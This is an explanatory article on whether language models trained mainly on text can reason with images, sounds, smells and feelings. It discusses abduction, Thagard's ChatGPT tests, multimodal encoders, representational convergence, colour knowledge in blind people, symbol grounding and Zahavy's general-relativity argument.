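# Can text-trained language models reason with images, sounds, smells and feelings?

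## What it is to reason with an image, a sound or a feeling

Much human reasoning starts from something other than words. A cook smells burning and goes to the oven. A doctor hears a murmur through a stethoscope and suspects a leaking heart valve. A non-verbal representation is a mental or machine state that stands for something in a form other than words, such as an image, a remembered sound or a bodily feeling. Philosophers and psychologists have long studied how people think with such states. Since ChatGPT made language models famous in late 2022, people have also asked whether a program that learned mainly from text can think this way, or do something that serves the same purpose.

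Paul Thagard, a Canadian philosopher and cognitive scientist, describes seeing a scratch along the side of his car and forming a mental image of a grocery cart sliding into it. The scratch is his evidence, and his hypothesis is the collision, which he pictures because he did not see it happen. The Italian philosopher Magnani (2009) quotes the example in *Multimodal Abduction in Knowledge Development* to support the wider thesis that, in reasoning of this kind, the evidence and the hypothesis can each take any sensory form, including pain and the feel of one's own movements.

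It helps to distinguish the evidence from the hypothesis, because either can be in words. Thagard might have read a neighbour's note about the scratch and then pictured the cart. Or he might have looked at the scratch and thought, in a sentence, that a cart had done it. When a language model receives a typed description of the scratch and answers "probably a shopping cart", both the evidence and the hypothesis are in words. Its success leaves open whether it could reason when one or both are not.

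### Abduction

Thagard's inference about the car is an abduction. According to his book chapter *Abductive Inference* (2010), the American philosopher C. S. Peirce used that word in the 1890s for inference that generates and evaluates explanatory hypotheses. *Abductive reasoning* (Thagard and Shelley, 1997) uses it the same way. Unlike a deduction, an abduction can reach a false conclusion from true premises. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody sees two former friends, Tim and Harry, jogging together. The natural conclusion is that they are friends again, but they may be former business partners who still have money matters to discuss and prefer to do so on a run.

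Magnani borrows a more formal definition of abduction from the logicians Dov Gabbay and John Woods. Let T be what a person wants to account for and K what the person knows. Neither K nor anything the person could readily add to it accounts for T. H is a hypothesis from outside K. If H were true, K and H together would account for T, so it is reasonable to conjecture H. The car's owner ends up with a conjecture worth acting on but still does not know what scratched the car. H can be a sentence or, equally, a mental picture of a collision. Magnani also allows abductions that explain nothing, as when mathematicians adopt an axiom because the theorems they want follow from it. Below, abduction means forming and judging hypotheses that would explain an observation.

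Tests of language models often fail to separate forming an explanation from judging one. *Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey, reports that existing benchmarks don't distinguish these two stages well enough, and that the field still has no widely adopted framework for defining or measuring abduction. *AbductionBench* (2026) lists earlier tests that include diagnosis from clinical case reports and reasoning about uncommon situations. Most of these tests use written passages, though some researchers have built visual versions with photographs.

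In Thagard's other examples, the sensation is part of the hypothesis. He recoils because something feels slimy, jumps because of a loud noise, or gags because the food is too salty. He explains his own behaviour by proposing a remembered sensation as its cause. To explain why somebody else recoiled, he has to project a sensation like his own onto that person. He thinks empathy works in the same way, except that he projects an emotion.

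### Four grades of competence

Whether a language model can reason with a smell is several questions in one. Experiments that seem to conflict sometimes test different abilities, so it helps to distinguish four of them.

The least demanding form is describing a sensation in words. Gas companies add a sulphurous compound to natural gas so that people will notice a leak, and a model can state correctly that the gas smells of rotten eggs. Someone born without a sense of smell could learn that from a safety leaflet, so the statement is weak evidence that the model can do more than learn from text.

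A model may also encode the similarity structure of a sense, meaning which items are near or far from one another. People judge the smell of lemon to be close to that of orange and far from that of diesel. To test a model for this, a researcher might have people and the model rate the similarity of all 45 pairs of ten smells, then correlate the two sets of ratings. A high correlation means that the model has the layout of the space, much as a table of distances between towns fixes the shape of a map but not which way is north. The model might still be unable to identify the smell of a lemon.

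Using a sensation as evidence is different, because the reasoner has to draw the conclusion from the sensation itself, not from someone's report of it. A mechanic hears a rattle that stops when she presses the clutch pedal, and she infers that the fault is in the gearbox. If the driver had typed "there's a rattle that stops when I press the clutch", a model with no hearing could have reached the same conclusion, but it would have been relying on the driver's hearing.

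The last ability is imagining a sensation as a hypothesis and comparing it with the sensation to be explained. A man wakes at a thump in the night. He imagines the sound of a book falling on carpet, then of the cat jumping off the wardrobe, and settles on whichever is closer to the thump he remembers. A machine that did the same would have to produce a candidate sound, internally or out loud, and compare it with a recording of the thump.

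These abilities don't always build on one another. A dog following a scent trail, for example, uses smell as evidence without describing it. Feelings add a complication, because the evidence in a feeling of unease comes from the reasoner's own body, where a camera or microphone can't detect it.

### Sentences and pictures

Representations also differ in format. A propositional representation is structured like a sentence or description, and its parts need not resemble what they stand for. In "There is a scratch on the front door, below the handle", the word "door" is not shaped like a door, and the position of the word "scratch" is unrelated to where the scratch is on the car. A pictorial representation preserves the spatial layout of what it shows. In a photograph of the car, the mark that stands for the scratch lies below the mark that stands for the handle, and a viewer can measure the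 proportions on the print with a ruler.

Each format makes some things easy. A picture has to put the scratch at some height, so a viewer can see at once whether the corner of a cart would meet it. A sentence can leave the height out, and it can express things that a single picture has trouble with, such as that there was no cart nearby or that either a cart or a bicycle made the scratch. Thagard (2026) argues in *AI Boom or Doom?* that pictures approximate the world to different degrees rather than being simply true or false, so an imagined collision can fit the scratch well or badly.

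A person could seem to see a picture in the mind's eye while the underlying brain state works more like a description, so the experience does not settle which format the brain uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* entry defines imagery by the experience, which resembles perception but occurs without the appropriate stimulus. Philosophers traditionally explained the experience by picture-like representations in the mind or brain, but that explanation no longer has universal support.

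The question is at least as hard for machines, because a language model's internal states are lists of numbers, which look like neither sentences nor photographs. Thagard accepts that these states contain no internal sentences but rejects the objection that they therefore can't be knowledge: "ChatGPT does not have a language of thought, but neither do people." He infers that knowledge is not limited to sentences. It also follows that nobody can tell the format of a model's reasoning from its inputs or outputs.

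### How a model gets from words, pictures and sounds to an answer

A language model's basic task is to predict the next piece of a text. The software splits the input into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and looks up a vector, an ordered list of numbers, for each one. In Thagard's illustration, the vector for "chipmunk" has 300 numbers; large models use thousands. The software also encodes the order of the tokens, so that it processes "the cat chases the chipmunk" and "the chipmunk chases the cat" differently.

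The vectors then pass through many layers. In each layer an operation called attention scores how much each token should contribute to the processing of another, and mixes the vectors accordingly. A network of adjustable weights then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the vector at the end of the text yields a score z for every token in the model's vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

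p(w) = e^z(w) / Σ e^z(v), where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Suppose the text so far is "The thing that scratched the car was a" and the vocabulary has only three words, "cart" with a score of 3, "bicycle" with 2 and "lemon" with −2. The exponentials of the scores are about 20.1, 7.4 and 0.14. Dividing each by their sum gives "cart" a probability of 73%, "bicycle" 27% and "lemon" 0.5%. The program picks one word, often at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

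In training, developers run the model on real text, compare its predictions with the tokens that actually came next, and use an algorithm called backpropagation to adjust the weights so that the right tokens become more probable. Later rounds of training use people's ratings of the model's answers, among other things. Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. Those steps are usually text, so a model that used a picture in its reasoning would have to hold it in its vectors or draw it.

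After the look-up step, nothing in this machinery requires a vector to come from a word. Thagard calls vectors the "common currency" of these models. His simplest case is an image of 10 by 10 dots, which becomes a vector of 100 numbers, one for the colour of each dot. Working systems commonly use an image encoder, a neural network that converts a picture into vectors that the language model can handle. A typical encoder cuts a picture of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, each with 768 numbers (a red, green and blue value for every pixel). The encoder's own attention layers adjust the vector for each patch to reflect its surroundings, and a final step gives these vectors the same length as the word vectors. The program then places all 196 in the sequence alongside the typed question. When the model processes "What made this mark?", attention can put weight on the patches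 that contain the scratch just as it can on the word "mark".

Sound needs one more step. A recording is a long series of air-pressure values. The software cuts it into windows of a few hundredths of a second and measures the energy at each pitch in each window. The result is a spectrogram, a chart of this energy with time along one side and pitch along the other. An audio encoder can convert the spectrogram into vectors much as an image encoder converts a photograph.

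The encoder therefore limits what the model can use. If a hairline scratch disappears when the software shrinks the photograph, it leaves no trace in the vectors, and the model can't recover it by reasoning. Some systems have no audio encoder. They transcribe speech into text and pass on the transcript, which drops the speaker's tone of voice and any rattle in the background. In terms of the grades above, such a system gets only words as evidence, though to the user it seems to hear.

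### Why a typed question does not test a text-only model

A text-only model is a language model trained without images, audio or other media. A multimodal model has also been trained to take in, and sometimes produce, images, audio or video. "Text-trained" covers any model that learned mainly from text, whether or not it was later trained on other media.

Most leading models are now multimodal, and Thagard finds the name "large language model" misleading for that reason. When a researcher types a question about colours into a current chatbot, the pictures it was trained on may contribute to a good answer, even though the question contains only text. Testing what a model can learn from text alone therefore requires one that was never trained on pictures, which in practice means an older model or one whose developers disclose its training data. A better test compares two models that differ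 only in whether they were trained on images. Even a text-only model has been trained on a lot of material about how things look, since sighted people wrote most of its data, and some of that data is computer code for drawing pictures.

### Thagard's tests of ChatGPT

In a 2021 book, Thagard rated the leading AI systems low on images, emotions, analogies and much else, and expected the gaps to take centuries to fill. He later wrote in *AI Boom or Doom?*, "I have never been so wrong so fast." Before that, *Can ChatGPT Make Explanatory Inferences?* (Thagard, 2024) proposed benchmarks for abduction and applied them to ChatGPT. Thagard concluded that ChatGPT made both creative inferences (forming hypotheses) and evaluative ones (judging them) in many domains.

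Thagard uses one example to answer the linguist Noam Chomsky and his colleagues, who had argued in the *New York Times* that such programs can describe and predict but not explain. They said that explaining why an apple falls requires understanding that it would not have fallen without gravity. Thagard asked ChatGPT 4 what happens when someone holding an apple opens their hand, what would have happened if the hand had stayed closed, and what would have happened without gravity. It answered each question correctly and gave reasons, and Thagard's son, an engineer, gave comparable answers.

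Another example is an experiment by the developmental psychologist Alison Gopnik, in which children work out which objects are "blickets" from whether they set off a machine, ignoring shape and colour. Gopnik and her colleagues had reported that LaMDA, an earlier Google model, failed at this kind of task. Thagard gave ChatGPT a version with "blicket" changed to "gooble", so that it could not look up the answer in published papers. It picked the right object at once and described how it had tested hypotheses about what set off the machine. He also had it choose between competing theories in more than 20 domains. For example, it preferred human energy use to random fluctuation as an explanation of global warming, and gave its reasons.

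He credits ChatGPT with explanatory inference because of this performance. On his account, understanding something means connecting it coherently with what one already knows, applying that knowledge to new situations, generalising from it and communicating it to others. He thinks ChatGPT does all of these, and he does not regard its lack of emotion and consciousness as an obstacle.

The tests are weak as experiments because one person asked the questions and judged the answers, and the apple answers had only one human comparison. Renaming the blicket prevents a search for the word, but the puzzle keeps the same structure, which a model could have learned from descriptions of the original study. ChatGPT's account of its own method is poor evidence of what it computed, and Thagard himself calls its way of evaluating theories opaque. Still, the conclusion that models can form and judge everyday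 explanations in words has held up well, and later models do much harder things.

The tests barely examine reasoning from evidence that isn't in words. The apple and the goobles were both described in typed text. GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT 4, had image training, so these questions did not go to a text-only model. However, ChatGPT 3.5, which had no image training, gave similar but briefer answers about the apple, so text training was enough for that question at least.

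Thagard's closest example to his own scratched car is a picture ChatGPT 4 produced of a Tesla getting scratched, in which a bicycle crashes into the car. He counts the picture as a representation of the bicycle, the car and the crash. At that time, ChatGPT made pictures by writing a description and sending it to DALL·E 3, a separate image generator. The idea of the bicycle may have been in the description, in which case the picture illustrated a hypothesis in words, or the image generator may have added it. Although the picture looks like a hypothesis in pictorial form, neither process would be the same as thinking of the collision by picturing it.

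In the abstract of his 2024 paper, Thagard writes that ChatGPT's abductions are limited to "verbal and visual modalities". He explains in his book that ChatGPT has no equivalent of the organs people use to hear, taste, smell and touch. It can correctly state the difference between a push and a pull in many domains, but people also know the difference from effort and fatigue. Thagard expects robots to close part of this gap by providing sight, sound and touch, but not the conscious experience of pushing.

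Developers soon removed part of this limit. Thagard posted the first version of the paper on 29 April 2024. Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single model trained on text, images and audio together. ChatGPT's earlier voice feature had worked from a transcript. Google's Gemini models accept video as well as sound. In the 2026 book, Thagard lists sounds and robot movements among the things developers can turn into vectors, and reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is training its Grok model on camera data from Tesla cars. No widely used chatbot has an input for smell, taste or the internal state of a body.

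## The view that language already carries what perception teaches

Some researchers think a model can manage without an input for smell or sound, because people have already written down most of what it would teach. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which an expedition lands on a planet whose inhabitants are long gone and finds only a huge archive of text. On this view, the expedition could learn a great deal about how the inhabitants perceived their world by reading it. People write about what they see, hear and taste, so the statistics of their writing preserve which colours look alike, which notes sound close and which flavours people confuse. A model would need only these relations to make inferences, not the sensations themselves. *Back into Plato's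 Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) traces a strong version of the view to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that text may make other media redundant because the part of the world that matters to people shows up in language.

Some of the relations are stated directly, as when a cook writes that limes are sharper than lemons. Others can be inferred from what tends to appear together. Mukherjee, Rogers and Schloss (2024) point out in *Large Language Models Estimate Fine-Grained Human Color-Concept Associations* that web pages contain code for their own colours. For example, the code FFA500 makes a browser show orange by setting the amounts of red, green and blue, and it may appear a few lines from the word "pumpkin". Since similar colours tend to have similar codes, even a text-only model gets a rough scale of colour from its training data.

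### A colour circle from ratings alone

This example uses invented numbers to show how a layout can be derived from relations. Suppose someone who has never seen a colour collects other people's similarity ratings, from 0 to 10, for red, yellow, green and blue. Four pairs (red-yellow, yellow-green, green-blue and blue-red) each get a 5, and the other two (red-green and yellow-blue) each get a 3. Subtracting each rating from 10 gives a distance, so the colours in the first four pairs should lie 5 units apart and those in the other two 7 units apart.

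She puts red on a sheet of graph paper at (0, 0) and yellow 5 units to its right, at (5, 0). Green has to be 7 units from red and 5 from yellow, which leaves (4.9, 5.0) and its mirror image below the line through red and yellow. Both fit the ratings equally well, so she picks the upper one. Blue has to be 5 units from red and 7 from yellow, which leaves (0.1, 5.0) or (0.1, −5.0). It should also be about 5 units from green. The upper point is 4.8 units from green and the lower one is 11.1, so she picks the upper one.

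The four points form an almost perfect square, and a circle of radius 3.5 around its centre passes through or very near all of them. Around the circle, the colours run red, yellow, green, blue and back to red, as on a painter's colour wheel. The circle comes from the ratings, not the procedure. If she had started with white, light grey, dark grey and black, with neighbours 3 units apart and white and black 9 units apart, the same steps would have produced a straight line.

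Psychologists call this method multidimensional scaling. With more items, a computer program searches for the placement that best fits all the distances. Marjieh and colleagues collected similarity ratings from GPT models, and these also correlated with people's ratings. When they applied the method to the models' ratings, they recovered the colour wheel. For musical notes, they got a spiral in which each turn is an octave.

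### What blind people know about colour

The philosopher John Locke doubted that words could teach anyone about colour. He reasoned that someone born blind might learn that marigolds are yellow and think "yellow" meant their texture. In the 1970s the psychologists Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper asked six adults blind from birth and 14 sighted adults to judge the similarity of every pair of nine colour names. The sighted adults' judgments formed a colour circle, but the blind adults' judgments did little more than separate warm colours from cool ones.

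Marmor (1978) ran a similar test with more people in *Age at Onset of Blindness and the Development of the Semantics of Color Names*. The study compared 16 students who had been blind from early infancy, 16 who had lost their sight later (at about 15, on average) and 16 with normal sight. Each student ranked 36 pairs of colour names, printed or in braille on cards, from most to least similar. All three groups' rankings produced a colour circle. The early-blind group's circle differed from the others only in swapping gold with yellow and purple with violet.

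The early-blind students differed more from one another than the group result shows. Some clearly had the circle and others hardly had it at all. A two-dimensional map accounted for only 44% of the variance in their rankings, compared with 79% for the sighted students. Rote memory of the rainbow doesn't seem to explain the successes, because the circle also appeared in the rankings of ten early-blind students who said they had not thought of the spectrum. They told Marmor they had learned about colours from chance conversations about things like rubies and sunsets, and from advice on how to dress.

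Shepard and Cooper's *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992) may be the best evidence that language teaches these relations. When colour-blind participants were given only colour names, their rankings produced the normal colour circle. When the same people saw the actual colours, the circle collapsed along the line from red to green, so they knew a difference between red and green that they could not see. However, the totally blind participants all fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision.

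A study by Judy Kim and colleagues (2021) tests Locke's point more directly. Emma Barratt reports in the British Psychological Society's *Research Digest* that only half of the 20 blind participants gave yellow as the colour of a banana. Yet the blind participants reasoned about colour much as the 19 sighted participants did. They thought two bananas were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they made similar inferences about invented objects when told only what kind of thing each was. So blind people can lack a particular fact about colour and still understand why things have the colours they do, which is arguably more useful for abduction.

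There are other gaps between what blind and sighted people know. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an earlier study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. In another study, both blind and sighted people judged elephants larger than bears, but only sighted people judged bears larger than cows. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people share the intuition that red is heavier than yellow, though more weakly. Blind people may also store such knowledge in a different part of the brain. According to the review *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, language-related regions encode the similarity of colours in blind people, whereas the visual cortex does so in sighted people.

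This evidence is a limited precedent for text-only models, which have no senses. Marmor's students had never seen red, but they had felt heat, handled fruit and heard people get excited about a sunset. Their case shows that language can make up for one missing sense in someone who has the others.

### Meaning as conceptual role

If blind people can reason about colour from relations alone, perhaps meaning consists mostly of relations. Piantadosi and Hill (2022) argue for this view in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, in response to a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In it, an octopus eavesdrops on two people's conversation until it can use their words correctly. It has never seen anything on land, so knowing how to use the word "coconut" would not help it pick one out. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on text cannot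 learn meanings because it lacks reference, the link from a word to the things it names.

Piantadosi and Hill reply that meaning can't consist of reference. People understand "justice", which has no object to point at, and "aphid-sized accordion", which names something that doesn't exist. Their main example is the postage stamp. We can imagine stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that ants make out of scent. Nobody has come across or even considered all of these, yet anyone who knows the word would recognise them as stamps. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that it will be delivered. The concept gets its content from its links to payment, letters and delivery. When credit cards changed what counts as payment, people knew at once that they could buy stamps with them.

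Philosophers call this conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill also give the example of the physics formula f = m·a, which relates force, mass and acceleration without fully defining any of them. Most people have only a vague idea of what a force is, but their thoughts about the formula still mean something. The logical symbol AND gets its meaning, conjunction, entirely from how it combines with TRUE and FALSE.

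Piantadosi and Hill argue that a model could learn such roles from text because people's concepts produced the text and left traces in it. Astronomers can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements in a similar way. Piantadosi and Hill also cite mathematical results showing that one can sometimes reconstruct the geometry of a many-dimensional system from a single measurement repeated over time. Those results concern well-behaved physical systems, which are very unlike writing, so the comparison makes the claim plausible but doesn't establish it. They treat the question as empirical, and hold that one can settle which meanings a model has only by examining how its internal states relate to one another, whatever its training data.

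They also stop short of claiming that text is enough. They call reference "just one (optional) aspect" of a word's role, relevant to some concepts but not others, and concede that the octopus lacks part of the role of "coconut", such as what a coconut looks like. They add that models trained on several media match human judgments better than text-only ones, and that agency and a perceptual environment like ours may lead to the most human-like understanding.

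That concession matters here because postage stamps, which people define by what they are for, are the easy case for conceptual role. "Red" and "sour" have roles too, and blind people's reasoning about bananas and cars shows how much one can do with them, but it is much harder to believe that those roles are all there is to the meaning of the words. Researchers remain split on the wider question. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 poll in which about half of the language-processing researchers polled agreed that a text-only model could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

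### Whether models trained on different media converge

If text preserves the relations among things people perceive, a model trained on text and one trained on photographs should represent those things in similar ways internally. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that this is happening. As models grow and take on more tasks, they say, fewer ways of representing the data work for all of them, so models converge on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only shadows of real things, with images and texts as the shadows.

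They support it with a proof about an idealised world. Events happen, and each event produces exactly one photograph and exactly one sentence. For any two observations a and b, the pointwise mutual information measures how much more often they occur close together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose "lemon" appears in 1% of passages and "yellow" in 2%. By chance, both would appear in 0.02% of passages. If both actually appear in 0.2%, the ratio is 10, and the PMI, which is the natural logarithm of that ratio, is about 2.3. In the idealised world, photographs of two events occur together exactly as often as sentences about them, so the PMI is the same for both. Huh and colleagues show that one family of learning methods, which train a network to tell observations that occur together from random pairs, produces vectors whose similarity equals the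 PMI up to a constant. Such a network would therefore learn the same pattern of similarities from photographs as from sentences. To check this on real data, they built one layout of colours from language models and another from the colours that occur near each other in small photographs. Both roughly matched a standard map of human colour perception.

The proof depends on the one-to-one pairing, but real photographs and sentences don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this. They doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey the sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech". They expect only partial convergence where one medium carries less information.

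Huh and colleagues' main test used 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. For each pair, they found the ten images that a vision model places nearest to the image and the ten captions that a language model places nearest to the caption. The score is the average share of matching items in the two lists, so identical neighbours would score 1 and unrelated models about 0.01. Better language models scored higher, which was the main evidence for convergence. But the highest score was only 0.16, and they left open whether the gap between that and 1 was noise or a real difference.

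Later tests have mostly narrowed the claim. Larger models can score higher by chance, because they have longer vectors and more layers from which to pick the best match. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) corrected for this in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* by shuffling the pairs of images and captions and measuring how much agreement remained. For one common measure of the vectors' overall layout, the correlation between agreement and a language model's ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. For the nearest-neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. So the models increasingly share which items are neighbours, but not the distances between them.

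Koepke and colleagues found that even the agreement about neighbours is coarse. A set of 1,024 images may contain only a few cars, so both models pick those as the neighbours of a car photograph. With millions of images, the vision model can pick a car in the same pose while the language model picks a caption about the same make of car. The agreement score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 pairs to 0.008 with 15 million, while pairs of models trained on the same medium still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. When the neighbourhood was widened to the nearest 1% of items, agreement held steady as the set grew. The pattern was the same for video and sound. Longer captions helped, but only up to 100 to 250 words, so the missing detail in short captions is only part of the explanation.

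Researchers still dispute whether the trend continues. Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models and found that the agreement levels off for recent ones. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, attribute this partly to the captions. On a dataset with careful, detailed captions, language models that scored higher on a test of general knowledge still tended to agree more with a vision model (r = 0.66), even after the researchers cut the captions to a tenth of their length (r = 0.59). *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) also finds that correcting for noisy captions changes how models rank. With good captions, Herbst and colleagues measured agreement above 0.3 between text and vision models, against about 0.5 for two models of the same medium. However, they too used sets of 1,024 pairs, so their result doesn't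 show whether the models share the fine detail that Koepke and colleagues found missing.

This is decent evidence that text teaches a model roughly what goes with what, including how the broad categories that people see are arranged, but weak evidence that it teaches anything finer. Explaining Thagard's scratch requires a cart whose corner is at the right height, and the text and vision models differ on that sort of detail.

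### What relations leave open

The strongest objection is that relations don't determine which things stand in them. If every name in the square of colours moves one corner round, so that "red" sits where "yellow" was and so on, every distance stays the same. Someone whose experiences were shifted in this way would give the same ratings, so a reader could never detect the shift from the ratings. Marmor similarly concluded that her early-blind students knew how colour words relate to one another, but could not have pointed to the red thing if they had suddenly gained sight. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes a similar objection to the convergence hypothesis, arguing that measures of shared structure can't establish what the matching states are about.

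Real colours are less symmetrical than the invented ones, which helps a bit. People link red to heat and green to unripe fruit, and each link rules out some ways of swapping the colour names. But a blind person can connect the word "heat" to the feeling of heat, while a text-only model can only connect it to more words. Philosophers call this worry the symbol grounding problem.

*Agentic Large Language Models* reports an argument by Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen that people can refer to the Andromeda galaxy without having seen it because they belong to a community with a history of using the name, and that models trained on the community's writing may inherit reference in the same way. A little contact with the world may also help a model connect many words to what they describe. Piantadosi and Hill cite an experiment in which language models, after a few examples tying words to actual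 colours, could match their other colour words correctly, which suggests that the models already had the right relations among those words.

The third reply is that many inferences don't depend on whether language carries what perception teaches. Suppose a blind garage manager hears that there is red paint in the scratch on a customer's blue car, and that one of the three cars parked next to it was red. She reasonably suspects the red car, and her reasoning doesn't depend on what red looks like. A text-only model could make the same inference from the same report. Without the report, the manager could ask a colleague to look or send the paint to a laboratory, but the model would have nothing to reason from until somebody typed in the answer.

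## The view that such reasoning needs senses or a body

The blind students who reasoned well about colour could still touch, hear, taste and smell, but a text-only model has no senses. Many philosophers and psychologists think no amount of reading makes up for this. They give different reasons, and a flaw in one doesn't always affect the others.

### Symbols defined by more symbols

The psychologist Stevan Harnad named the symbol grounding problem in a 1990 paper. He imagined someone who knows no Chinese trying to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each entry leads only to more characters she can't read. Harnad argued that a program that handles symbols purely by their shapes is in the same position. He was building on the philosopher John Searle's Chinese Room, a thought experiment in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rule book, without understanding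 a word.

Harnad thought that only some words need their own link to the world. On his account, a system needs sensory records of things and learned detectors for the features that mark out a category, and it can attach its basic names to those. Definitions can then give it the meanings of other words. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes and reads that a zebra is a striped horse could pick out the first zebra she meets. So solving the problem requires some contact with the world, though perhaps not much, and a model with an image encoder arguably has some already.

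Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who devised the eavesdropping octopus thought experiment, raised a similar worry about language models in 2020. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and something outside language, above all what a speaker intends to get across. They compare learning this relation from text alone to training a model on a huge collection of computer programs, with no inputs, outputs or explanation of what the commands do, and then asking it to run one.

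In their story, an angry bear chases one of the speakers, who asks the other how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus intercepts the message but can't give a useful reply. Bender and Koller typed a similar plea into GPT-2, a 2019 model, and its continuations didn't help. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears, because people have written so much of it down. Bender and Koller could answer that the reader supplies the meaning of that advice. But then the model's lack of meaning need not affect which conclusions it draws from a description, and those conclusions are what matter for abduction.

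### Thinking as a partial replay of perception

The American psychologist Lawrence Barsalou's theory of grounded cognition holds that when people think about a thing, they partly re-run the brain activity that went with perceiving it, acting on it and having feelings about it. Someone who thinks of a dog reactivates fragments of how dogs look, sound and feel to stroke, and perhaps a little of the fear or affection that came with them. These simulations are usually partial and often unconscious, so they don't require a vivid mental image. Barsalou extends the theory to abstract words. He suggests that when a person thinks something is true, they partly relive the experience of comparing an idea with a scene and finding that they match.

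Barsalou and Ling-ling Wu asked people to list the properties of a watermelon or of half a watermelon. People mentioned the seeds and the red flesh more often for the half, as they would if they were picturing the fruit, because the rind hides the inside of a whole watermelon. In another experiment, people were faster to confirm that a blender can be loud after confirming that leaves rustle than after confirming that cranberries are tart, apparently because switching from taste to hearing takes time. Brain scans also show that reading "kick" activates some of the motor areas that people use to move their feet.

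These findings don't establish that understanding depends on simulation. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza pointed out that Pavlov's dogs salivated when they heard a bell, but didn't recognise the bell by salivating. The motor areas might likewise respond after the reader has understood "kick". Word statistics could also explain some of the results, since people who write about cut watermelons tend to mention the seeds. Barsalou and colleagues later proposed that people use word associations as well as simulation, and that the associations are often enough for easy tasks.

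Even if the theory is right about people, a machine might reach the same conclusions by other means. To rule that out, somebody has to identify a kind of thinking that words can't support.

### Zahavy's case from general relativity

Everyday puzzles, such as explaining a scratched car, are a poor test of this reasoning because the internet holds thousands of similar cases. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, summarise a similar objection by the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues, that a model can recombine the many finished explanations in its training text into something that looks like a new hypothesis, without noticing a surprising fact and setting out to explain it.

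Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, therefore chose a case with no near match, Einstein's general theory of relativity, which explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. Tom Zahavy, a Google DeepMind researcher who worked on the theorem-proving system AlphaProof, argues that a current language model, given what people knew before Einstein, could not have invented the theory. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main meetings, accepted the work as a position paper in 2026.

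Zahavy starts from a diagram that Einstein drew in a 1952 letter to his friend Maurice Solovine. A curved line rises from sense experience at the bottom to a set of axioms, the basic assumptions of a theory. Scientists deduce specific statements from the axioms and check them against experience. Einstein held that no logical path leads from experience to the axioms.

To describe the jump, Zahavy uses Peirce's three kinds of inference. If the rule is that a cart leaves a scratch when it hits a car door, deduction goes from the rule and a collision to a scratch. Induction goes from many collisions and scratches to the rule. Abduction goes from the rule and a scratch to a collision, but it can also produce a new rule, which is the use that interests Zahavy. In the January text he denies that models have any mechanism for abduction. The Decoder's *Language models can't spark scientific revolutions,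 but world models might* reports a narrower claim, that models can pick the most likely of several known explanations, as a doctor does in matching symptoms to a disease, but can't invent a cause for which language has no template. The narrower claim is easier to defend, since models clearly do make everyday abductions.

The new rule in Einstein's case was the equivalence principle. In Newton's physics, gravity pulls on a falling body with a force m_g × g, where m_g (gravitational mass) measures how strongly gravity acts on the body and g is the strength of gravity. The body's resistance to being pushed is its inertial mass, m_i. Its acceleration a therefore satisfies

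m_i × a = m_g × g, so a = (m_g / m_i) × g.

All bodies fall at the same rate only if the two masses are equal. Experiments had shown that they were, to about one part in a billion, but Newton's theory gave no reason why.

In 1907 Einstein imagined a person falling from a roof. Anything the person lets go of stays alongside them, so there is no gravity in their immediate surroundings. He also imagined a physicist in a lift being pulled through empty space at a steady acceleration. When the physicist releases a hammer and an apple, the floor reaches both at the same moment. To the physicist they seem to fall at the same rate, because nothing is pulling on either of them. If gravity and acceleration are the same thing, objects on Earth fall together for the same reason.

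Testable consequences then follow by deduction. Suppose a beam of light enters the lift horizontally and crosses three metres to the far wall in a hundred-millionth of a second. If the lift accelerates upward at the rate of Earth's gravity, the floor rises about 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ metres in that time, less than the width of a proton, and the beam hits the wall that much lower. If gravity is equivalent to acceleration, gravity must bend light too. Arthur Eddington and his colleagues measured starlight bending near the Sun in 1919.

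Zahavy argues that induction could not have led to the principle, because a learning system improves by reducing the gap between its predictions and the data, and Newton's theory left almost no gap. The one known anomaly was a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers attributed to an undiscovered planet they called Vulcan. Zahavy says a system looking for the simplest fit would probably also have added a planet, because curved spacetime complicates the theory before simplifying it.

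He also cites an experiment by Keyon Vafa, Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who trained a model on simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's law of gravity. According to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, the model produced a different law for each system, all of them wrong. This illustrates well how a model can predict successfully without finding the law, though a model trained on orbits is very different from one trained on physics books.

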